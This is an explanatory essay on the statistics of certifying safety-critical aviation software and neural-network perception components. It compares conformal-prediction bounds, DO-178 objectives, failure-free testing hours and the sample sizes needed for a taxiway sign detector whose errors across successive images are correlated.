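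Luo and colleagues probably overstate how many samples conformal prediction saves. They compare the roughly 1/δ examples needed for their marginal guarantee with about 1/δ² for a guarantee on one particular system. The second figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 599 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence. The exact binomial calculation requires 59 if the system misses none of them. A marginal guarantee needs about 20, so the saving is roughly a factor of three.

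### A filter that can be too cautious

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* uses conformal prediction to decide when a safety filter should take over. A simulated car has to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. Its ordinary controller has no collision avoidance, and under that controller the car crashed or left the road in 23 of 50 trials.

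The filter estimates how safe the car's next state would be and subtracts an error bound. If the result isn't positive, a learned safe policy takes control. Designers of earlier filters of this type picked the margin without formal guidance, and the researchers present conformal prediction as a principled way to set it. They calibrated five filters on 10,000 simulated states with a permitted miss rate of 6%. An ensemble of the five cut violations to 4%, while the individual filters ranged from 2% to 22%.

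Violations did not fall steadily as the permitted miss rate was lowered, even though a lower rate gives a larger error bound, which makes the filter intervene earlier and should make the car safer. The filter with the largest error bound had a 22% violation rate. The researchers give two likely reasons. Fifty trials is a small number, and a very cautious filter takes over far from the other vehicles, in situations that were rare in its safe policy's training.

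The 6% applies to the safety estimate for a single state, and only if the states met in use are exchangeable with the calibration states. The researchers acknowledge that the filter's interventions can break this condition, so they add a second certificate, for which they run the finished system from new starting points and count violations over whole drives. For the ensemble, which had two violations in 50 trials, their formula gives an upper limit of about 12% on the violation probability at 95% confidence.

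### A requirement of one in 10,000

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) start from a requirement and work towards the evidence for meeting it. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and Moss at Stanford. In an illustrative hazard analysis, they classify a failure to detect the runway as major and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. For one-hour flights with one approach each, that is ten times the rate usually allowed for a major failure.

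They ran the detector on simulated approaches at different distances and glide angles, fitted a model of where it fails, and computed a failure probability from that model, without using conformal prediction. They stopped early, after 33 iterations, to show what an applicant could do about a bad result. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the permitted rate. As a remedy, they propose switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the requirement. They also suggest improving the detector in the regions where it fails and checking the simulator against real flights.

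Durand and colleagues' real certification data could not have shown a failure rate as low as one in 10,000 approaches, because the 3,488 images came from only nine flights. If all the images were independent and the detector made no mistakes on them, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.086% per image. Nine flights without a failure would show only that the rate is at most 28% per flight. Durand and colleagues avoided putting images from one landing into both the training and the certification set, a precaution that makes sense only because such images resemble each other. Showing a rate of one failure in 10,000 approaches directly would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

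A more recent system also relies on many images from few flights. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) describes a vision system calibrated on 481 samples from seven runs, with a permitted miss rate of 10%. On a further flight, the error bound held for 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable, because samples from the same run depend on each other and the final controller differs from the one used for calibration. They thin the samples at random to weaken the dependence. Seven independent runs alone could not support a miss rate below 35%.

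### The distance to aviation targets

The table gives the lowest miss rate that each calibration set could support at 95% confidence, assuming independent samples. The last two columns show how many times higher that rate is than 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, the hourly targets for major and catastrophic failures.

| System | Calibration data | Permitted rate | Lowest supportable rate | Multiple of 10⁻⁵ | Multiple of 10⁻⁹ |
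|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway box | 1,852 images | 30% | 0.16% | 160 | 1.6 million |
| Flight-test monitor | 50 unsafe runs | Varied | 5.8% | 5,800 | 58 million |
| Driver warnings | 50–70 unsafe examples | 5% | 4.2–5.8% | 4,200–5,800 | 42–58 million |
| Overtaking filter | 10,000 states | 6% | 0.03% | 30 | 300,000 |
| Xwing detector, by image | 3,488 images | – | 0.086% | 86 | 860,000 |
| Xwing detector, by flight | 9 flights | 0.01% per approach | 28% | 28,000 | 280 million |
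| Refuelling, by sample | 481 samples | 10% | 0.62% | 620 | 6.2 million |
| Refuelling, by run | 7 runs | – | 35% | 35,000 | 350 million |

Some of these figures are optimistic. The 0.16% for the runway box holds if every calibration image contains a correct detection and engineers rank one error per image, the largest of the errors on the four sides. Zouzou and colleagues used a separate margin for each side, and simply dividing δ and β among the sides then gives 0.95%. The flight-test monitor uses the same 50 runs to score new situations and to set its threshold, so its scores are not independent, and the 5.8% strictly applies only to a version with 50 separate calibration runs.

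The multiples are only rough because they compare targets set per flight hour with miss rates measured differently. For the two warning systems, the comparison also requires multiplying the miss rate by how often dangerous situations arise, which brings the result closer to the target.

### When one case sets the bound

At the lowest failure rate a calibration set can support, the bound equals the largest calibration error, so one bad label can set it, as the insect on the drone's lens did. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces the successor to the runway dataset, reports that people labelled the original's real images by hand. Durand and colleagues had outside contractors label their images and checked a random sample of each batch. If one label in a thousand were badly wrong, a calibration set of 1,852 images would have an 84% chance of containing at least one such label, and checking a tenth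 of the labels would miss any given bad one nine times out of ten.

If that label is off by 100 pixels, every box in service grows by 100 pixels on each side. A box of about average size, 170 pixels square, becomes 370 pixels square. A runway that exactly filled the original box would fill only about a fifth of the enlarged one. The rule that discards poor overlaps would remove some bad labels before calibration, but it would also remove the network's own worst errors.

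Bounds based on a few large errors also vary a lot between calibration sets. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) measures this for a model that predicts car drag, with a permitted miss rate of 10%. The researchers drew 500 random calibration sets of each size. With 40 cases, where the standard bound is the fourth-largest error, the standard deviation of the interval's width was 4.77 in the paper's scaled units. With 200 cases, where the bound is the twentieth-largest error, it was 1.85. Average coverage stayed close to 90% throughout.

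More data makes the bound steadier only if the engineers keep the claimed miss rate the same. If they collect ten times as many cases to claim a miss rate ten times lower, the bound is again the largest error in the set, and rarer faults and labelling mistakes have had ten times as many chances to appear in that set.

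## Flight-control software: why testing to one in a billion was abandoned

Aviation faced this sample-size problem long before anyone tried to certify a neural network. By the early 1990s, airliners relied on software for functions whose loss would be catastrophic, and the target failure rate for those functions was 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Groups at NASA and at City University in London calculated how much testing it would take to show that a program met such a target, and both found the amount far too large to be practical.

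Some engineers object that a program can't have a failure rate at all. It doesn't wear out, and if it fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone repairs it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, replies that only the fault is deterministic. Nobody knows when the aircraft will next produce an input that triggers it, so failures still arrive at random. If each input triggers a failure with probability p and the program processes K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

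1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

### How long the test would take

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, used this model to calculate test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times as strict as the regulators' figure. A system that just meets this limit fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, and if n copies run side by side, the first failure comes after 10¹⁰/n hours on average. The middle column below gives their results, and the last column applies the rule of three to the regulators' target.

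| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | Failure-free test for 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 340,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli point out that the shortest possible test stops at the first failure, but a verdict based on one failure is very unreliable. They also say that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers rarely get more than ten copies.

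Developers usually fix bugs as they find them during testing, so the program improves as they go. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate after the latest fix, which might make the long final test unnecessary.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the testers removed bugs, and on the fitted curve each fix divided the rate by about four. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second processes 360,000 of them in a ten-hour mission, so the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per mission becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the curve held down to that rate, the developers would reach it after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years.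 Across the six programs, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The growth model therefore shortens the test by a factor of about 2 to 25, but the required factor is about a million. It can't do better because it predicts the failure rate just after the last bug was found, and finding a bug that an input triggers with probability p takes about 1/p inputs.

Littlewood shows the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In a large set of IBM problem reports, about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of operation. For safety-critical software, he is more concerned that the last fix may have introduced a new fault. A cautious assessor would treat the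 repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the repair, so the program would have to pass the original test again.

### Running the tests faster

If a test takes R seconds per input, the average time to the first failure is

R × (inputs per mission) / (failure probability allowed per mission)

A program with few inputs per mission is therefore much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.14 million years for a program that reads ten inputs a second, about 32 years for one that reads an input every hour, and 16 days for one that reads an input every month. This doesn't help with flight control, which needs ten inputs a second or more. Slower systems also tend to do more computing per input, and someone or something has to check every answer. Even for a program that reads one input a minute, with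 tests run a thousand times faster than real time and a growth model applied, the wait for the last bug came to between 19 and 66 years.

Computers have become much faster since then. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One processor core could run the algorithm about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second when it also checked the answers. At Butler and Finelli's target failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, the first failure would come after about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs on average. Running that many inputs would take one core 11 years without checking the answers and about 36,000 years with checking. With 10,000 cores, the run with checking would take 3.6 years.

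Computing time no longer rules out this kind of testing for a small program whose output depends only on the current input. Flight-control software is harder to test this way because it keeps information from earlier inputs, and a realistic test has to be a long sequence with the right timing. Ashmore himself considers real-time software a problem case. He says that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million per hour with 99% confidence would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he thinks is barely plausible.

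Looking back on the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that emulators have made very extensive testing feasible, which leaves the question of whether the emulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the checker cannot detect a certain kind of dangerous fault, no number of passed tests will remove that doubt.

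### An even chance of lasting as long again

Their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, takes a Bayesian approach. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose the assessor has no idea what the hourly failure rate λ is and treats all values as equally plausible. A program with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after t hours without a failure, the updated density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance that the program survives another s hours is then

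∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from 0 to infinity

When s = t, this is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing.

An airline wants much better odds over a much longer period. A thousand aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million hours. For a 90% chance that a program runs that long without failing, the assessor needs nine times as many failure-free hours beforehand, or 540 million. Reducing the chance of failure in the next hour to 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion failure-free hours.

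These figures depend on the vague prior, and an assessor with good evidence from elsewhere could start from a better one. But even with the vague prior, the Bayesian calculation is no more pessimistic than the classical one. It gives a probability of e^(−δt) that the true rate exceeds δ, which falls to 5% at t = 3/δ, as in the rule of three.

### A standard without failure rates

The committee that wrote DO-178B in 1992 considered numerical limits for software errors but decided against them. In a passage that Littlewood quotes, it explains that it did not trust the existing estimation methods enough to base certification on them. The 2011 revision, DO-178C, keeps this position. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote DO-178C's warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

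Developers instead have to meet a list of objectives that grows with the severity of a failure. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 28 objectives in DO-178B for level D, 57 for level C, 65 for level B and 66 for level A. The objectives cover plans, reviews, tests and records that let an inspector trace each requirement to the code and the tests. At each level, people outside the development team must carry out some of the work. At level A, tests derived from the requirements must also exercise the program's branches very thoroughly. Rushby notes that, besides testing the code, this forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code itself and exposes code that no requirement calls for.

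Apart from how much of the work must be independent, Levels A and B differ by only one objective, but the corresponding failure targets for hardware differ by a factor of 100. Rushby calls this a conundrum because all the objectives concern correctness, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

One answer, which he credits to work by Strigini, Littlewood and others, is that the evidence bears on whether the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure and so has a failure rate of zero. Meeting more objectives could then make perfection more probable, even though it doesn't measure how often an imperfect program fails. That seems to me the best available reading of the standard, but it requires a probability of perfection at level A, and nobody has a well-founded number for that.

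The lack of a failure rate for software also affects the rest of the safety assessment. Analysts calculate the probability of a dangerous event using a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to it. They use measured or estimated rates for hardware, but Ashmore says they often give software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which effectively removes it from the calculation.

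In his example, the dangerous event happens if component C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails at a rate of 10⁻² and C at 10⁻⁵. With a software failure rate of 10⁻³¹, C accounts for practically all the risk, so the engineers will try to improve C. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate of C, and the engineers would have spent their effort on the wrong part.

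### Does careful development deliver 10⁻⁹?

Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. There is little data on how reliable programs turn out to be under a given development process. Even with plenty of data, an assessor would know only the average, and the next program might be worse. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini recall summarising the DO-178B position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove that software achieves it, settling for an insufficient method. Some people called that summary a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody tracks how often formally "proved" properties turn out to be false.

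The defenders' main evidence is the service record. Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years, and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. Rushby attributes this record partly to the guideline and partly to the industry, where aircraft designs change slowly, investigators examine every accident, and the few companies involved have long experience.

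At Rushby's illustrative figure of 3,000 flight hours a year per jet, 27,000 jets fly about 80 million hours a year and pass a billion in about 12 years. A billion hours without such an accident would support a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence, for all the software on an aeroplane combined. The calculation is rough, since not all of those jets carry software developed to DO-178B. It also pools many different programs, so it can't certify any one of them, especially a new one. Littlewood similarly notes that engineers have evidently built some extremely reliable systems, but learned how reliable they were only after long service.

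The wording "failed to implement its requirements" excludes accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were unsafe. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software held back the spoilers and thrust reversers until it detected weight on both main landing gear legs. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor classify all three accidents this way. Under Rushby's definition of perfection, which compares the program with the requirements it should have had, they would count as failures.

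Daniels and Tudor see this as a reason to put more work into requirements, which engineers can state in formal languages, check for gaps and contradictions, and trace through to the code. They cite a 2018 trial on six automotive functions that contained 48 planted errors. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. The tool based on formal methods, made by Tudor's company, was 60% to 80% faster and also found a 49th error that nobody had planted. The trial is decent evidence that formal methods save time, but it doesn't show how many dangerous faults remain in a program that passes.

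Daniels and Tudor agree with Littlewood and Strigini that statistical tests cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini report that some people cite their argument in support of DO-178B. The two pairs disagree about what should follow. Littlewood and Strigini want an explicit statement of how confident anyone can be that a system meets the target, even if the answer is embarrassing, and suggest that society might have to accept a less demanding target or do without the system. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini still held that the expensive analyses behind such claims are often wrong.

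### Counting hours already flown

Outside aviation, some standards allow a numerical case for software. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level has a permitted range of failure rates for the whole function, including its hardware. An annex describes how to support a claim for existing software with its operating history. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the failure-free hours this takes for software that runs continuously.

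| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |

These hours are for the lenient end of each range. The annex's table, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, generally lists ten times as many hours because it uses the strict end, where SIL 4 corresponds to 10⁻⁹ per hour and requires three billion hours at 95% confidence.

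Widely used software can accumulate tens of millions of hours, so the lower levels look attainable. Ladkin's objection is that the hours count only under conditions that few operating records meet:

- The chance of failure stays constant and doesn't depend on what the program did before. In practice, each run usually has to start from the same defined state.
- Inputs in the new use follow the same distribution as those in the record.
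- The operators noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure masked.
- No unnoticed feature of the environment affects the program.

He gives examples of how these can go wrong. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the program will sometimes fail, despite its clean record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

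Daniels and Tudor describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule of three would put its failure rate below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but it would fail the next day. They add that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours unless the developers can show that the change doesn't matter.

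A common proposal is to run a SIL 3 safety function on an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice the number in the table. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) reject this proposal in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. They treat everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown as a single input. Such a long sequence will hardly ever occur twice, and they can't see how anyone could show that the same sequences will occur in the new use. Their demand is stricter than the statistics require, since samples from one distribution need not repeat. But the client still has to show that the old and new uses produce sequences from the same distribution, which is hard to do for an operating system in a new product. Conformal prediction places essentially the same condition on calibration images.

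The method works best for simple protection systems that wait for a demand, respond and reset. Littlewood reports that the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, handled about 46,000 test demands without failing, the number needed to show a failure probability below one in 10,000 at 99% confidence. Daniels and Tudor, despite their objections, accept that the statistics may suit a simple interlock with no memory.

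Operating history can also support a weaker claim. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can't demonstrate the level of safety that avionics needs. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, he bounds the expected number of accidents by taking into account that maintainers correct faults once they appear and that other safeguards may stop a failure from becoming an accident.

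### A learned component under the same rules

Like conventional software, a trained network that no longer learns in service always gives the same output for the same input, which is the property that started this dispute. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong, which is how Littlewood describes a conventional program with faults. So if determinism exempted software from failure rates, it would exempt networks too.

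For a neural network, however, the evidence used in place of a measured failure probability is much weaker. An inspector can trace a requirement for the spoilers to the lines of code that implement it, but can't trace a requirement to find the runway to particular weights, because training sets millions of them together and none has a separate job that a reviewer could check. Testing the branches of the code also reveals little, because the program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and it follows much the same path whether the weights are good or bad. A team could meet the tracing and branch-testing objectives for the surrounding code and learn almost nothing about how often the network misses a runway.

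The case for possible perfection is weaker still for neural networks. Developers of conventional software try to remove every fault they know of and can reasonably hope that no dangerous ones remain. But network developers expect errors on some new inputs and measure how often they occur on held-out images, so they can hardly ask a regulator to assume there are none. The DO-178B committee's reason for leaving out numbers is also weaker here, because trustworthy methods do exist for measuring error rates around one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

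## An airport sign detector: from a rate per flight to a rate per image

Engineers could test a network with a few thousand images if they could convert a failure target per flight hour into a permitted error rate per image of one in a hundred or one in ten. Pai proposes such a conversion for a camera system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system warns the crew if they are heading into a restricted area, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. The example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai keeps that paper's targets and timing but revises the fault tree and replaces the probability calculation.

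### From the flight hour to the sign

The system can also brake automatically, but Pai covers only the warning. The pilots still have to look for the signs themselves, so the warning matters mainly when something distracts them. The safety assessment therefore treats its failure as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The conversion to single signs goes like this:

1. An average flight lasts four hours, so the target allows a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻³ per flight.
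2. The fault tree leaves a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, for signs that the detector overlooks.
3. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so each sign gets half, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Pai describes the last figure as a rate per flight or per taxi operation, but after the halving it is a rate per sign. The labels are equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

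Fault trees normally contain only hardware failures, but Pai adds the network, arguing that it has a definable failure probability. Pai also notes that a warning can fail to appear while every part of the system is working, because the network didn't recognise the sign. This corrects the earlier assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning system.

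The minor classification is open to question. *Runway Sign Classifier*, from an earlier project by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, assigned assurance levels to three uses of a similar detector. Showing signs to the pilot as an aid needed level D, the level for minor effects. Triggering cockpit warnings or automatic braking needed level C, and steering an aircraft autonomously needed B or A. On that scheme, Pai's warning system would belong at level C, where the usual target is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

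### Twelve images per sign

At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The design uses twelve images per sign, so it needs about ten images a second.

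The network looks at each image separately. Conventional software then counts the detections and confirms a sign if there are at least six among the twelve, in any order. It overlooks the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If the twelve results are independent and each is a miss with probability δ, the probability of overlooking the sign is

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) · δⁱ · (1 − δ)¹²⁻ⁱ, with i running from 7 to 12

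Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. For a miss rate of 0.1, the first term is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. A miss rate of about 0.124 per image just meets the target. Pai therefore requires a measured miss rate of at most 0.1 and a true miss rate of at most 0.124.

The miss rate the network is allowed depends on how many detections the software needs for confirmation. The network could miss 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only 8% if seven were needed. A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, but Pai leaves these for later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and allowed a miss rate of 19%, using a Poisson distribution with little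 justification. In the binomial formula, those values give 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which is twice the target.

One of Pai's derived requirements is hard to reconcile with the others. It limits the fraction of images missed in a set of twelve to 0.187, which is the mean plus one standard deviation for a network with a miss rate of 0.1. This allows at most two misses per set, although the software tolerates six. If the limit applies to every set, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed it for about one sign in nine, even if the images were independent.

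### How many images to test

A measured miss rate can differ from the true one, so Pai adds a generalisation bound, which EASA's guidance also asks applicants to take into account in the safety assessment. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the difference between the measured and true rates within a tolerance ε, except with probability β, the engineers need

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

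independent images. (Pai writes δ for what this reference calls β.) The gap between 0.124 and 0.1 is 0.024, and Pai halves it as a safety margin, so ε is 0.012. With β = 0.001, the formula gives 7.6009 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 images.

Pai chooses a β of the same order of magnitude as the failure target. This is only a convention, because β is the risk of an unrepresentative test set, while the target is the risk of overlooking a sign. The sample size is also larger than necessary, as Pai acknowledges, because Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account the shape of the distribution. By an exact binomial calculation, fewer than 1,800 independent images with a measured rate of 0.1 are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the true rate is below 0.124.

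Either number is feasible for an ordinary development project. The calculation appears to have turned a target of one failure in 5,000 signs into a test that allows a miss in one image in ten.

### When successive images fail together

All twelve images show the same sign in the same light, through the same lens, and are taken about 1.6 metres apart. The sign grows by less than a third between the first image and the last. If low sun or a layer of snow makes the network miss the sign in one image, the network will probably miss it in the next one too. The network has no memory of earlier images, but its misses still aren't independent, because the images are alike.

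Suppose the twelve images always fail together. A network that misses 10% of images then overlooks 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate, and the other eleven images add no protection. The engineers have to show the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on whole encounters with signs. At 95% confidence, this takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000 encounters

without a single overlooked sign. Pai's 26,393 images would make up only 2,199 complete encounters. Even if the system confirmed the sign in all of them, they would support a rate of only 0.14% per sign, nearly seven times the target.

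The gap widens quickly for stricter targets. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other severity classes, which Pai does not cover. The four-hour flights, the detector's one-tenth share of the total, the two signs per flight and the six-out-of-twelve rule stay the same. The last two columns give the smallest test sizes needed for 95% confidence if no failures occur.

| Class | Target per sign | Permitted miss rate per image, if independent | Images needed, if independent | Encounters needed, if images fail together |
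|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% | 23 | 15,000 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2% | 48 | 1.5 million |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1% | 95 | 150 million |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6% | 186 | 15 billion |

If the images were independent, 186 of them without a miss would be enough for a catastrophic failure condition. Nobody would accept that. The calculation is correct, so the fault must be in the assumption of independence, which supplies almost all of the apparent safety. (The small tests are also impractical for another reason: a network with a true miss rate of 10% would get through 23 images without a miss only 9% of the time.)

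Dependence between images from the same encounter causes two problems. First, it makes a set of images less informative about the miss rate per image, by a factor of at most twelve if different encounters are independent. Engineers can avoid this fairly easily by taking one image from each of 26,393 encounters. Second, even if they knew the miss rate per image exactly, they couldn't calculate how often seven of twelve images fail together without observing whole encounters or having other evidence about how errors cluster.

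Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but says that the binomial model only specifies what the network must achieve, and that verification must use real image sequences without relying on the model. This division is reasonable, but it no longer reduces the amount of testing, because the requirements to be verified include the original one, a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ of overlooking a sign. Without further assumptions, verifying that requirement takes the 15,000 encounters. Pai also argues that a component verified against the requirements meets the safety target by construction. That is true if the requirement per sign is among those verified, but a network that has passed only the test on single images may still overlook one sign in ten.

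In *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) study the same problem in programs that run a computation repeatedly, as control software does. They warn that successive executions are often not independent, and that assuming independence can make the calculated dependability differ significantly from the real one. They also consider missions that fail only after repeated non-fatal errors, which is how the sign detector fails.

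### Isolated errors and weak regions

Real networks lie somewhere between the two extremes. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) discusses where they lie. It reports on joint work by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021 on a system that searches camera images for other aircraft. Like Pai's, the system has a network that processes single images and conventional software that combines the results over time.

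They describe two situations in which the network makes a large error on one image. In the first, the error is isolated, and changing a single pixel would correct it. The next image is slightly different, so an error on it is no more likely than usual. In the second, the aircraft is operating in conditions for which there was little training data, or in which the task is intrinsically harder. The next image comes from the same conditions, so another error is more likely than average.

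Counting detections works less well when errors are concentrated in certain conditions than when they are isolated. Suppose the sign detector misses 9.5% of images in most conditions but 60% in low sun, and that 1% of signs appear in low sun. It still misses 10% of images on average, as Pai requires. But it overlooks two thirds of the signs in low sun, even if the images within each encounter are otherwise independent. Those overlooked signs are 0.67% of all signs, or 33 times the target.

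A weak region can be much smaller and still make the system overlook signs at the maximum permitted rate. This happens if one sign in 5,000 appears in conditions where the network always fails, even if it makes no other errors. Those signs raise the average miss rate per image by at most 0.02 percentage points. Pai's tolerance of 1.2 percentage points is 60 times as large, so a test of the average can't reveal them.

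Cima and colleagues recommend reducing such weaknesses as far as possible and checking the average error separately in different parts of the operating space. The data requirements for Dmitriev and colleagues' sign classifier list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, three ranges of camera height and three ranges of sideways offset from the sign, which divide the operating space into 432 combinations. (This count leaves out the three listed ranges of distance, because distance changes during an approach.) If all combinations were equally common and the network failed completely in one of them, it would overlook 0.23% of signs, nearly 12 times the target.

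Divided evenly, 15,000 encounters would give each combination about 35. A total failure in one combination would be obvious. But 35 encounters without a failure show only that the system overlooks fewer than 8.2% of signs in that combination. Checking subsets is a good way to find large weaknesses, and it needs far less data than certifying each subset to the target. But it finds only weaknesses that match the chosen categories, so it could miss a problem with signs half hidden by a parked vehicle if no category covers them.

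More training data can help if the network was trained on too few examples of some condition, but it helps less if the image doesn't contain enough information. In one of Cima and colleagues' examples, a helicopter occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and the next few images are unlikely to show it much better.

### Hours, flights, encounters and images

The next table converts the sign detector's share of the target between units and gives the number of failure-free samples needed at 95% confidence. In the single-image row, any missed image counts as a failure.

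| Unit | Permitted failure rate | Samples needed | Equivalent flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hour | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 30,000 hours |
| Flight of four hours | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,500 | 30,000 hours |
| Encounter with a sign | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 | 30,000 hours |
| Single image | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 180,000 | 30,000 hours |

The last column doesn't change because each conversion only multiplies or divides. Halving the length of the unit halves its permitted failure rate, so the engineers need twice as many units, which amounts to the same flying time. Pai's method needs much less flying because the binomial formula raises the miss rate to the seventh power, which is valid only if the images are independent.

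The proportional conversion relies on the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The safety filter that reads its sensor 36,000 times an hour therefore meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour if its error rate is at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision. That limit may be much stricter than necessary. If wrong decisions come in runs of twelve on average, there are a twelfth as many runs as wrong decisions, so an error rate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ per decision is enough. In the extreme case where all the decisions in an hour are wrong together or right together, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per decision, which is 36,000 times the limit from the union bound.

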